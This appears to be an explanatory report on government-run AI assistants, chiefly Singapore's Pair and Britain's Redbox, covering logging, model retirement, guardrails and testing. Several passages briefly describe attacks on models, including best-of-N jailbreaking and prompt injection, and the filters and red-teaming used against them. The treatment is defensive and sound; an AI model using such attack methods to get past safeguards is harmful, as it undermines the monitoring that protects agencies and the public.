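# In-house government language model deployments and their safety tradeoffs

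## What an in-house government assistant is and who controls each part

An in-house government assistant is a chat or drafting tool that a government body builds or operates for its own staff. Examples include Singapore's Pair and the US State Department's StateChat. Civil servants use these tools to summarise papers, draft letters and search internal guidance. The underlying language model is usually a vendor model, meaning one that an outside company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Mistral trained and supplies under contract or licence. The government and its suppliers therefore share control of the assistant, and how they divide it varies from part to part.

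A department can instead buy a finished product, such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT. The company then supplies the interface, accounts, filters and model, and chooses which settings to offer. A state can also train its own model, which costs much more but gives it control down to the training data. An in-house assistant falls between these two options. The government writes the interface and connects its own documents. It then either reaches a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters a user can run without the maker's involvement.

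OpenAI's withdrawal of older models in early 2026 showed the difference between buying the product and renting the model. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Nothing changed in the API at that time, so a ministry with its own tool built on GPT-4.1 could keep using the model, while a ministry that had bought ChatGPT had fifteen days' notice. Business and enterprise customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April, but only inside the customised assistants they had made within ChatGPT.

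### One request, step by step

Suppose a finance ministry rents the models for its assistant through Foundry, the model service in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and an official asks the assistant for a one-page summary of an internal memo on pensions.

Officials log in with government accounts, and the ministry decides who has one and what each role may use. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes the usual pattern, in which administrators assign roles through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, and the application sends a token with each request. The token typically expires after an hour. The ministry's system identifies the individual user, while the cloud host needs to identify only the customer account that sent the request.

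The official then types into an interface that the ministry wrote. The ministry decides whether old conversations stay visible, whether auditors can read them and what warnings appear.

The assistant searches the ministry's files to find the memo. Microsoft says that in Azure's version of this step, the documents stay where the customer keeps them, and the service retrieves relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model therefore receives the official's one-line request plus pieces of the memo. Anyone at a later stage who can read prompts can also read those pieces.

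The ministry adds standing instructions, which accompany every request and tell the model, for example, to write plainly and cite paragraph numbers. Ministry staff can change these instructions at any time. Until recently, customers could store such instructions on OpenAI's platform as reusable prompts, but OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the feature's end date and told customers to move the text into their own code.

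Next, a guardrail, a filter outside the model that can block a prompt or an answer, checks the request. The ministry may run its own guardrail before anything leaves its systems. Azure runs another while the model works, and the customer can configure its thresholds.

If the ministry has a model gateway, the request passes through it next. A gateway is a government-run layer that connects to several vendors' models and picks one for each request, so staff keep the same interface when the model behind it changes. It is also a convenient place to collect telemetry on who uses which model, how often and with what errors.

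The ministry chooses, within limits, where the cloud host processes its requests. Hosting is fully onshore only if data is both stored and processed in the country. Under Azure's "Global" option, stored data stays in the geography that the customer selects, but processing may happen in any geography where the host runs the model. OpenAI's own API offers storage in ten regions but guarantees processing in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. Customers in Britain, Japan, Australia or Singapore can store their data at home, but it may be processed abroad.

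The model writes the summary but stores nothing. Microsoft says its models are stateless, meaning they don't retain prompts or answers, and that it doesn't train foundation models on customers' text without permission. During training, before the official made the request, the maker determined how the model answers and when it refuses.

The answer returns through the guardrails to the user's screen. By then several records of the exchange may exist. The ministry logs the prompt, the uploaded files, the answer and the user's identity. Some Foundry features keep conversation history in the customer's part of Azure, where the customer can delete it at any time. The host may also keep a copy for abuse monitoring, which the host's staff can open.

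The national cases below mostly concern four of these powers: holding the logs, deciding when the model changes, setting the safety rules and testing the result.

### Logs and abuse monitoring

In abuse monitoring, a model maker or cloud host checks prompts and answers for uses that its rules prohibit. The default terms vary. OpenAI keeps logs of all API use for up to 30 days. Microsoft's system looks for signs of abuse and may select a sample of prompts and answers for review, first by software and then by people if necessary. Google has different rules for different classes of model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company has required data retention for its strongest models since 9 June 2026. These are the Mythos models, which are available only to approved partners, and the Fable models, which are on general sale and use the same underlying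 model with extra safeguards.

| Route to the model | What the vendor side keeps by default | Who may examine it | How a customer can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | Abuse logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | OpenAI | Zero retention or modified monitoring, with OpenAI's approval |
| OpenAI models on Azure (Microsoft) | A sample of prompts and answers after signs of abuse | Microsoft's software and authorised staff | Modified monitoring, with Microsoft's approval |
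| Most of Google's own models on its cloud | Suspicious prompts, for up to 90 days | Authorised Google staff | A Cloud Master Agreement, which exempts the customer by default |
| OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Google staff for flagged prompts; automated tools of Google and the model maker | Zero retention for some models, with the maker's approval |
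| Claude Fable and Mythos on any platform (Anthropic) | All prompts and answers, for 30 days | Automated systems; a small group of approved reviewers for flagged content | A temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers, on Fable only |

Whether a model's maker can see prompts sent through a cloud host depends on the service. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure itself and says that prompts are not available to OpenAI. AWS, Amazon's cloud, likewise promises that it never shares inputs and outputs with model providers. By contrast, Anthropic operates the Claude service on Azure, even when it runs on Microsoft's machines, and can review content that its safety systems flag. Microsoft names Anthropic as the data processor. Safety scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's systems outside Azure, though without the text of conversations.

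Anthropic says that data retained on Google Cloud stays there, but Google says that customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must enable sharing of prompts and answers with Anthropic. Both can be true if Anthropic's tools examine the data within Google's cloud, but an agency would want that arrangement written into its contract.

Customers can apply to limit this storage and review. If Microsoft approves a customer for modified abuse monitoring, both the storage and the human review stop. The customer can confirm this in the Azure portal, where the ContentLogging setting appears as "false". Automated review may continue, and if it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can throttle or suspend the account, or ask the customer to accept human review again. OpenAI's approved customers are responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI can also, with written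 notice, make particular models ineligible for zero retention for specific customers.

Private logs reduce safety by making abuse harder to detect. Microsoft concedes that without human review its detection of abuse "may be less accurate". Anthropic argues for keeping data because some attacks show only across many requests. For example, in best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If a system discards every request after checking it, each variation looks like an isolated oddity. Stolen credentials present a similar problem, which is probably more worrying for a government because an intruder with an official's account can ask the assistant to summarise anything that official is allowed to read.

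Both companies are developing ways around the conflict. OpenAI presented its version in contrast to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that run across related interactions while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI learns each alert's category and severity, and the customer gets the full alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design, due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. The monitoring data can sit in the customer's cloud account under the customer's own keys, Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of it, and the flags go to the customer's staff. In the meantime, eligible customers can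 use Fable without data retention, though Anthropic may modify or withdraw this arrangement, according to its *Covered Models*.

These designs considerably improve custody for a government. However, the vendor still decides what counts as a suspicious pattern, and the agency's staff have to read the alerts.

### Model updates and retirement

Version pinning means fixing an application to one dated version of a model, so its behaviour does not change unannounced. On Azure, Microsoft lets customers choose one of three settings for a standard deployment: upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade only when the current version expires, or never upgrade automatically. A deployment set never to upgrade stops working on the day the model retires. Until then, Microsoft keeps the trained parameters of a generally available model fixed, and says that security patches to the surrounding software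 do not affect the model's outputs.

A model version can be pinned only until its retirement date, which the vendor sets. On Azure, this is normally 18 months after launch. New customers lose access at 12 months, and existing customers get at least 60 days' notice before retirement. Microsoft grants no extensions and may retire a model sooner if it finds a security or compliance problem.

In Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for US public bodies, a model's retirement date follows the commercial one. Microsoft lets customers try the replacement about 90 days ahead in the commercial cloud, but only about 30 days ahead in the government cloud. An agency whose test documents must stay in the government cloud therefore has roughly a month to test the replacement.

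For example, when Microsoft retired the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments in the commercial cloud to GPT-5.1. In the government cloud, the automatic upgrade was to GPT-4.1, an older model, wherever a matching deployment existed. By June, a Microsoft schedule listed 14 October 2026 as GPT-4.1's retirement date in the commercial cloud. Unless Microsoft adjusted the date for the government cloud, an agency that accepted the upgrade would have to change models again after about six and a half months.

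OpenAI's own API has a different retirement schedule. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, with less notice if safety or compliance demands it. But on 14 October 2026 it gave only three months' notice that GPT-4.1 would retire on 14 January 2027. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits to 60 days' notice. Anthropic told customers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Bedrock, as does Google for the Claude models it hosts, so an agency has to check the date for its model on the service it uses.

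A pinned version is predictable, which suits a department that has checked a tool for one job and whose staff have learned its quirks. The department also keeps every fault in that version. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their newer models as safer than the ones they retire. They have an interest in customers upgrading, but a pinned application does miss any improvement there is. Advice on Microsoft's community site is to vary the policy by risk: high-risk or regulated uses are upgraded by hand after explicit certification, important ones upgrade when the old version expires, and low-risk ones follow the new default. That seems sensible if the agency has someone who can do the certification.

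### Safety configuration

Several parties control what the assistant will refuse or allow. The model maker trains the model, and the ministry writes the standing instructions and access rules. The ministry controls only some of the filters. It can adjust thresholds on Azure's guardrails, but Anthropic applies its usage policy and real-time safety classifiers to all traffic, including traffic from customers with zero data retention. A ministry can generally add a restriction by itself but often needs a vendor's consent to remove one.

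Governments have legitimate reasons to want some filters removed. A cyber-defence team has to analyse malicious code, and police have to summarise violent threats. A filter tuned for the general public may block both. Looser filters allow this work, but they also allow a malicious insider, or an intruder using an employee's account, to make the same requests.

Vendors have tended to monitor use more closely when they loosen a model's restrictions. Google offers a "Cyber Permissive" version of its Gemini 4 Argon model and reserves the right to log its prompts and answers for up to 30 days. It also logs all traffic from recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models when a customer uses them within Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity work, but exempts ordinary use of the same models. The agencies with the strongest case for fewer refusals may therefore have to let vendors retain more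 of their data, often their most sensitive material.

Some rules have no exceptions. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any that its classifier flags for manual review, even for customers with zero retention, because US law requires it to report such material. A child-protection unit that uploaded case files could not opt out of this scanning and retention.

Customers used to be able to change a vendor's model more deeply by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and from 6 January 2027 even active existing customers will be unable to start new jobs. That pushes agencies back towards instructions and filters, which they control but which don't change the model itself.

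### Evaluation capacity

Evaluation capacity is the staff, test sets, access and authority that an agency needs to measure a model's behaviour and act on the result. The basic exercise is a regression test, which runs the same tasks on the old and new versions to find what got worse. For the finance ministry, this might require two hundred real memos with summaries that experienced officials have approved, and a few people able to judge whether a new summary has dropped a crucial caveat. OpenAI advises customers to run a similar test on representative requests before they switch. Authority is easy to overlook, but a test that finds a serious problem is of little use if nobody can hold back the upgrade.

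The agency also has to maintain the tests. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard and API to close on 30 November 2026 and pointed customers to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool. Anthropic removed temperature, the setting that controls how random answers are, in an API version dated 21 October 2026, so a test script that still sends it gets an error. These are small repairs for a software team, but an agency with a single part-time evaluator could spend much of the month that Azure Government allows on them.

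Suppose an agency's gateway offers four models, each with an 18-month life. If the agency adopts each model on its launch day, it faces a retirement every four and a half months on average, and more often if it adopts them later. The people who handle these retirements are likely to be the same few who run the service and answer security questions.

Few public bodies have such people to spare. Open Contracting Partnership (2025), a non-profit that works on public procurement, argues that governments must build in-house expertise to evaluate AI tools and manage vendors. It cites an assessment by the civic-technology group Code for America in which capacity building was the weakest area for US states, with most still at an early stage. An agency without evaluators can run an in-house assistant, but it relies on the vendor's account of how the model behaves.

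### Better oversight, or dependence in another place

The case for running the assistant in-house is that the agency controls more of it than a buyer of ChatGPT or Copilot would. The agency writes the interface and decides what its logs contain and how long to keep them. It can put its own guardrail in front of any vendor's model, choose within limits when to upgrade, and switch suppliers through a gateway, as the State Department did when it changed StateChat's model in March 2026. Auditors can examine records that no company can withhold. The agency's team also learns enough from building the tool to ask vendors difficult questions.

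Critics reply that building in-house shifts this dependence rather than ending it. In *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (May 2026), the British rights group Privacy International criticizes a lack of transparency about how AI models store and process data on officials and citizens, "whether built in-house by government" or bought from outside. Its example of an in-house tool is the UK's Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations and runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The group reports that British officials call their partnerships with AI companies "collaborations" rather than "procurement", saying they intend to scale the tools up, not use them off the shelf. Open Rights Group (2026), another British campaign group, warns of "reliance capture" and calls for procurement rules that avoid vendor lock-in and for open-source alternatives to proprietary systems.

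Privacy International's criticism seems stronger on processing than on storage. Cloud documentation now covers many questions about where prompts go and who can open them, though the details vary by host. Nothing comparable explains why a model summarised a memo one way rather than another, and an agency that owns the interface knows no more about that than one that bought the product. The criticism also concerns the public as much as the state. A ministry can learn more about its assistant from in-house logs, but citizens learn nothing from them unless the ministry publishes something or an auditor gets access.

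The disagreement is largely about whether an agency could replace its supplier in time. If the agency has already tested a second model on its own documents and can switch within the 30 or 60 days it may have, no single company has much power over it, although it still depends on the few companies that train the most capable models. A gateway makes the switch technically easy, but the agency needs its own test results to know whether the second model can do the work.

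## Singapore: Pair and the government's own safety filters

Pair is the Singapore government's general-purpose AI assistant, which public officers use to draft papers, research policy, write code and analyse data. Open Government Products (OGP), an independent division of the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), builds it on models rented from outside companies. GovTech has also built its own filters and testing tools, so Singapore is a good case for studying how far a government can control a vendor's model from the outside.

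### From a Word plug-in to regular use

According to *Pioneering AI Solutions for Public Good*, by Open Government Products (OGP), five people built the first version of Pair as a Microsoft Word plug-in at an OGP hackathon, then turned it into a chat tool. OGP's quarterly history of the product says that in the second quarter of 2023 the team connected Pair to OpenAI's models on Azure and to Google's PaLM, tried it with seven agencies and opened a beta test to 5,000 officers. All public officers got access in the third quarter. For government devices cut off from the internet, OGP also made Pair Intern, which works by email and which about 1,100 officers were using by early 2024.

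In May 2025 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said there were about 50,000 regular users. That was a third of all officers and twice the 2024 figure (Abdullah, 2025, *More Public Officers Using AI Chatbot to Enhance Productivity*). By June 2026 more than half of the country's 150,000 officers were regular users, according to GovTech (The Star, 2026, *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers*).

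*Pair* (2026), a report card from Open Government Products (OGP), puts monthly active users at 94,559 in the third quarter, about 63% of the public service and 4% fewer than in the previous quarter. Meanwhile, infrastructure costs rose 49% to S$2.25 million, about three-quarters of Pair's total cost. OGP doesn't explain the increase, but in the same quarter it added web search and a connection to officers' SharePoint files, both of which can make prompts longer and more expensive to process.

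These figures only loosely measure how much officers rely on Pair, since a monthly active user may have opened it only once. Official figures for the share of officers who have ever used it also differ. The digital ministry told parliament in November 2025 that about 80% of officers had used Pair Chat (MDDI, 2025). At about the same time, Open Government Products' *Empowering officers with Pair Chat* gave the figure as 70%.

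### Which models Pair runs and who decides

OGP moved Pair Intern to GPT-4 Turbo at the end of 2023. In the third quarter of 2024 it upgraded Pair to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, citing better performance, more recent knowledge and room for longer inputs. In 2026 the trade publication GovInsider named Claude Sonnet 4 as the model behind Pair Chat in *An infrastructure-first approach as key to scaling public sector AI*. That is probably out of date, since Anthropic has since retired even the following version, Sonnet 4.5, from its own service. OGP's 2026 report card lists Pair's costs, staff and new features but not its model, so citizens can't tell from it which company's model helps draft government papers.

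Other official descriptions of Pair are out of date. In March 2025, at least five months after the move to Claude, GovTech's *Features & Roadmap* (2025) still described Pair as running on the same models as ChatGPT. GovTech's undated page *Pair* repeats this and adds that the models were trained on datasets adapted to the Singapore government. OGP's history mentions vendors' models, custom instructions and documents that officers upload, but no such training. These are probably what "contextualised" means in practice.

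The Pair team seems to choose the model. OGP lists the Claude upgrade among the team's releases for the quarter, alongside document upload. GovInsider writes that GovTech can swap the model without rebuilding the product. In late 2024, the team prototyped Pair Engine, a tool for building applications across different models.

According to GovTech's *Pair* (2025), the AI Policy Group in the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group approved the assistant, and the government's digital office decided how sensitive a document officers may put into it. It is unclear whether a new model needs fresh approval, which matters because a new model may come from a different vendor with different data retention terms.

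### What Pair logs and what officers may enter

During the trial, Open Government Products promised in *Pair* that the tool "does not log any data on Azure". Microsoft monitors for abuse by default, so the promise presumably depended on special terms. It covered only one of the two clouds Pair used at the time and did not address what the government stored on its own systems.

OGP and GovTech have since made three other statements, each with a different scope:

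- The undated GovTech page places the data on officers' own government-issued devices.
- Open Government Products' *Empowering Singapore's public officers with AI* (2024) promises "no logging by LLM providers".
- GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) is narrower and promises that third-party cloud providers log no citizen data or sensitive government information.

The first of these can't be a complete account today, because officers now share custom assistants and their reference documents with colleagues, and those files have to be stored centrally. GovInsider's claim that data "stays within government systems" also needs qualifying. Anthropic does not release Claude's parameters for customers to run themselves, so every prompt to Claude has to reach machines operated by Anthropic or a cloud company, even if neither stores it.

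None of the four statements covers what the government keeps, or for how long. It keeps at least some usage data, since GovTech had counted 9.66 million messages from 50,409 users by March 2025. Whether it also keeps the text of those messages matters for oversight. If OGP deletes conversations quickly, an auditor can't reconstruct how an officer used Pair to prepare a decision, but keeping them creates a central store of drafts and questions from tens of thousands of officials that would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service.

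The promise about providers also restricts which models OGP can offer in Pair. Under Anthropic's retention rule, OGP could not offer Fable or Mythos without breaking that promise, unless it qualified for the temporary exemption on Fable.

Officers may use Pair with material up to "Restricted / Sensitive Normal". "Restricted" is a level of secrecy, and "Sensitive Normal" is a level of harm that a leak could do to a person or organisation. The undated GovTech page splits the label into three classifications, "Restricted", "Sensitive" and "Normal", which could mislead an officer about what is allowed. For comparison, GovTech says officers may enter only public data into tools like ChatGPT.

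Even within these limits, some of the material is sensitive. GovTech describes its internal AI tools as "sandboxed from sensitive citizen data", while OGP advertises that clinicians use Pair to audit clinical notes. Hospitals may remove patients' names first, and "sandboxed" may only mean that Pair is not directly connected to citizen databases. The new SharePoint connection makes Pair's access to sensitive data a more pressing question, since Pair can now search an officer's files without the officer pasting anything in.

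The Workers' Party, Singapore's main opposition party, questioned the government about such rules in July 2026. Teo replied that agencies must have technical and contractual safeguards that match the data's classification, and that the approach the government set out in January 2024 still applied (The Workers' Party, *Written answers to WP's oral questions and written questions*, 2026).

### Sentinel: filters between the application and the model

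Sentinel is GovTech's shared guardrail service for government applications, designed to work with any language model. When an officer types a question into a chatbot that uses Sentinel, the chatbot sends the text to Sentinel, which runs the guardrails the agency has chosen. Each guardrail estimates how likely the text is to break its rule, and the agency can adjust how high that estimate must be before the chatbot blocks the text. If the question passes, the chatbot forwards it to the vendor model. The chatbot can also run the model's answer through Sentinel before showing it to the officer.

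GovTech's 2025 list contained five guardrails, two of them unfinished:

| Guardrail | What it checks | What it looks for | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard | Prompts and answers | Unsafe or offensive language in the Singapore context | Available |
| PromptGuard | Prompts | Jailbreaks and prompt injection (text that tries to override the application's instructions) | Available |
| Off-Topic | Prompts | Requests outside the application's purpose | Available |
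| System-Prompt-Leakage | Answers | Disclosure of the application's standing instructions | Coming soon |
| Cloak | Prompts and answers | Personal data | Direct integration coming soon |

Sentinel was then in closed beta, limited to public officers and government applications. GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* reported that by April 2026 GovTech had built Sentinel into PlatformAI, a service through which agencies reach pre-approved commercial models. Agencies that use PlatformAI therefore get the filters without having to connect them. It is unclear whether Pair, which is older than PlatformAI, sends its traffic through Sentinel.

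GovTech built its Off-Topic guardrail without any record of real misuse to learn from. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) set out the method in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*. They described the problem in words, had a language model generate varied prompts to fit the description, and trained a small classifier on the results. The classifier compares the user's prompt with the application's standing instructions to predict whether the prompt is relevant. It beat simpler rules of thumb and also caught jailbreaks and harmful requests, since a request for bomb-making advice is irrelevant to a chatbot about annual leave. The same approach should work much less well for a general assistant like Pair, where almost any request could be relevant to someone's work.

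### AI Assistant Desk: rules for what agents do

GovTech is preparing a second layer of control for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as well as writing text. AI Assistant Desk, a suite of tools that would give every officer a personal assistant, includes a registry that records who owns each agent and what it does. GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, said the rules could stop agents from deleting files or emailing people outside the government, and could limit the number of recipients per message. Automated checks would also look for offensive language in prompts and answers. Goh said these security layers stay the same when GovTech adds or replaces a third-party tool.

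A ban on actions is more reliable than a text filter. Software that refuses every deletion command will do so whatever the agent's reason and however the prompt is worded. But the ban covers only the actions that someone thought to list. An agent that can't delete a file might still overwrite it with a blank page, and one that can't email outsiders can still send a colleague a wrong figure.

In June 2026, AI Assistant Desk was still in development. Some officers were testing it, and GovTech planned a wider release later that year. In October, the government was still running trials and reviewing its frameworks for agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

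### Testing the assistant and the filters

OGP built Pair Rome, a test suite for Pair, in the last quarter of 2024. OGP describes it only as a way to ensure the quality of answers in the context of Singapore's public officers, and gives no test questions, scores or pass mark. Pair switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet a quarter earlier, so the suite probably could not have guided that change, but it could serve as a regression test for later ones.

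Litmus is GovTech's testing service for generative AI applications across government. Its tests can run automatically whenever developers change an application's code and at regular intervals, according to GovTech (2025). The regular runs are more useful for detecting vendor changes, because a vendor can alter a model or its filters without any agency changing its code. GovTech tells agencies to test with Litmus and add Sentinel before launch.

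*Measuring What Matters* (2025) sets out the reasoning behind this kind of testing. The GovTech framework draws on tests of several chatbots and an internal pilot. Published safety research mostly tests a model alone, but an agency's application adds standing instructions, retrieved documents and guardrails, each of which can create or remove a risk. Under the framework, each organisation should therefore write its own list of harms and keep testing after launch.

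GovTech's most detailed published results concern its language filters. The work began with the observation that filters from large American companies often miss abuse in Singlish, the local variety of English that mixes in Malay and Chinese words. *LionGuard* (2024) gives the example of a message containing "CECA", the initials of Singapore's trade agreement with India, which some people use as a slur for Indian immigrants. LionGuard flagged the message as hateful, while OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's filters all passed it. But LionGuard missed a message calling Malaysian permanent residents "leeches", which OpenAI's and Meta's filters caught. The examples suggest that an agency would do better to run a local filter and a general one together than either alone. GovTech's Sentinel service combines in-house and third-party guardrails, according to its *Features & Roadmap* (2025).

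*Lost in Localization* (2025) measures the gap more systematically. It introduces RabakBench, a set of about 5,300 test items in local languages, and runs commercial filters from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI on them. Its F1 scores combine the share of harmful messages that a filter finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On Singlish, Amazon's Bedrock filter scored 71 out of 100 for hateful messages, 56 for violence, 30 for insults and 27 for self-harm. A filter would score 27 if it found 27% of the self-harm messages and 27% of its alarms were correct. An agency that relied on Bedrock's default self-harm category would have a poor safeguard for a chatbot that talks to distressed teenagers in Singlish.

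Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *LionGuard 2* that GovTech's current filter does better than several commercial and open-source systems across 17 benchmarks. The filter covers English, Chinese, Malay and, partially, Tamil, and was already in use within the government when they published. GovTech staff led the design and testing, but anyone can check the result because the team released the classifier's parameters and part of its training data.

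LionGuard 2 also depends on OpenAI. An OpenAI embedding model turns each message into a list of numbers that represent its meaning, and GovTech's small classifier uses those numbers to grade the message for each type of harm. This saves GovTech the cost of training a large model. But OpenAI does not release the embedding model, and a different one would produce numbers that the classifier was not trained on. If OpenAI retired the model, GovTech would have to retrain its filter. A government can therefore switch its assistant from GPT to Claude and still need OpenAI's model to check Claude's output.

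GovTech has 3,900 employees, far more than most governments' digital agencies, but only eight people worked on Pair in the third quarter, five of them engineers. GovTech has also been cutting staff. In November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong promised continued support for officers it had laid off, according to CNA's *GovTech must keep renewing capabilities, will continue to support retrenched officers* (2026).

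### What a filter outside the model can't catch

An outside filter checks the prompt and the answer for predefined kinds of harm. It works well when the harm is visible in the text, because an identity-card number, a slur, a familiar jailbreak or a copied passage of the system prompt is recognisable whichever model is in use. The vendor can't weaken the filter by retraining the model, and the government can keep it when it changes vendors. In its playbook, GovTech recommends using outside filters in addition to the model's own safety training, not as a substitute for it.

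Much of the work officers do with Pair can go wrong in ways that Sentinel's guardrails would not detect. Suppose an agency uses Pair's batch feature to summarise 2,000 comments on a housing plan, and the model gives too little weight to objections from older residents. The summary is polite, relevant and free of personal data, so all five guardrails on Sentinel's list would pass it. They would also pass a policy brief that omits a crucial exception, or working code with a security hole. Someone has to compare the answer with the source material or inspect the code to find these faults.

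Better filters could close part of the gap. GovTech lists hallucination, where a model invents facts, among the risks Sentinel addresses, but none of the five guardrails on its 2025 list is specifically for it. A guardrail that compared each answer with its source documents would catch some inventions, but it would probably need another language model to do the comparing, and that model would make mistakes too. Stricter settings would also block more harmless messages. If officers send a million harmless messages and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, it interrupts legitimate work 10,000 times. Those interruptions would fall mostly on people such as social workers and police officers, whose ordinary cases involve violence and self-harm.

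Some faults are visible only when many answers are compared. A model might write slightly less warm references for job applicants from one ethnic group than for those from another, even if no single reference is objectionable. A filter that checks one message at a time would miss this pattern. A filter also cannot make a model answer a question that the vendor has trained it to refuse. Repeated tests can detect both problems, so Pair Rome and Litmus probably matter more for Pair's reliability than Sentinel does.

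When a test finds a fault in the model's behaviour, the government can rewrite the model's instructions, stay on an older version until the vendor retires it, or switch to another model, but it can't retrain Claude. Singapore has some capacity to train its own models, notably SEA-LION, which the national programme AI Singapore trained on Southeast Asian data, but Pair's documented models all come from American companies. Filters also don't help if a model becomes unavailable, as happened to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

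Models and filters may also be weak in the same languages. In a red-teaming exercise in Singapore, where testers tried to make models misbehave, safeguards failed more often in regional languages than in English, according to *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). LionGuard 2 only partially supports Tamil, one of Singapore's four official languages.

Outsiders can download and test LionGuard 2, but not Pair, which runs only on government devices. GovTech's *AI and Data in Singapore's Government* describes the agency as "both the builder of government AI and a steward" of the standards for it. If Pair Rome showed that a new model was worse at summarising objections to government policy, the public would find out only if GovTech, which built Pair, published the result.

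## United Kingdom: Redbox, its closure and the departmental tool that continued

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a team of engineers inside the British government, built Redbox, an assistant much like Pair, and published its code as open source. The government gave Redbox to more than 6,000 officials and closed it in 2025. By then, the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) had made its own version from that code. The department kept its version running and now calls it DBT Assist.

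### The two official records

British departments publish standardised transparency records about the algorithmic tools they use. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed i.AI, described the original tool in its record, *Redbox*, published in April 2025. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) described its own version in a record also titled *Redbox*, published that October. Both records include usage figures for February 2025.

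| | i.AI's Redbox | DBT's Redbox |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 2,000 in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and the prime minister's office | About 200 in a trial, with around 50 active each day |
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini; the user chose | Claude 3 Sonnet; DBT chose |
| Stored conversations | Kept in the UK for 30 days | A copy of every interaction in DBT's own data store |
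| Who could read them | Nobody, including administrators | Approved product staff, data scientists, evaluators and senior leaders |
| Reported testing | Security tests and unspecified tests by i.AI | Document-search tests, surveys, a diary study, interviews and monitoring of feedback |
| Human review | The user checked each answer | The user checked each answer, with citations to help |

Officials could use either version with material marked up to "Official-Sensitive", which covers routine government information that needs extra care but isn't secret. i.AI told users in its terms not to upload personal data. Before Redbox, staff had no language model they could use with material marked up to that level, and the Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT outright.

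i.AI deliberately put "the thinnest possible wrapper" around the models. Its engineers had found that detailed standing instructions improved some tasks but produced confusing answers in others. As a result, the vendors' training and filters largely determined what Redbox would refuse. An official who got a refusal from one company's model could also try the same question on another's, so in practice the most permissive model on the menu set the limit.

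In its record, DSIT answered "No" to the question about external suppliers and "N/A" to the one about data access terms. Presumably i.AI took these questions to be about who built the tool. But prompts went to models from three outside companies, and the record doesn't show whether any of them could retain the text. The promise of UK storage covers i.AI's own databases and doesn't specify where the models processed the requests.

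The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* (June 2025) reported, based on a freedom of information reply, that Humphrey, the suite of government tools that included Redbox, ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. DSIT had named the models in Redbox seven weeks earlier, so the article's new information was mainly about the rest of the suite. According to *UK government's AI tool raises regulation concerns*, a summary of the Guardian's story, the government paid for the models as it used them, through existing cloud contracts. This arrangement makes it easy to drop a vendor but gives the government little occasion to negotiate its own terms on data retention or notice of model changes.

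Both records describe tools that rely heavily on users to catch mistakes. i.AI printed a reminder under every answer that models can be wrong. The two risks DSIT published from its register were that users might treat Redbox as a search engine or start using it without enough training. The training programme was still in preparation when 2,000 people had access. DBT's list of risks included inaccurate or biased answers and over-reliance, and its version cited the source passages for users to check. Citations help users spot invented claims but are much less useful for spotting omissions, because an official would have to read the whole document they had asked the tool to summarise.

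DSIT wrote that Redbox was meant to provide access to models, "not to evaluate, improve or rank them". DBT did test how well the tool found relevant passages in documents, and it set a high threshold of 0.65 for a passage's similarity to the question, discarding any that scored lower. For the model itself, however, DBT quoted Anthropic's published results, such as 79% on a broad multiple-choice exam and between 40.5% and 55.1% on mathematical problems. Those scores are weak evidence of how well Claude summarises a brief on a trade dispute.

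### Officials' prompts as public records

The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request information held by a British public body. In early 2025 the magazine New Scientist used it to request the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. DSIT refused because the history included personal prompts, according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*. When the magazine limited its request to prompts Kyle had written in an official capacity, DSIT released them. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience.

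DSIT chose to release the material without a tribunal order, and other departments remain free to decide differently. The release is therefore a legal precedent only in a loose sense, though New Scientist has since described it as one.

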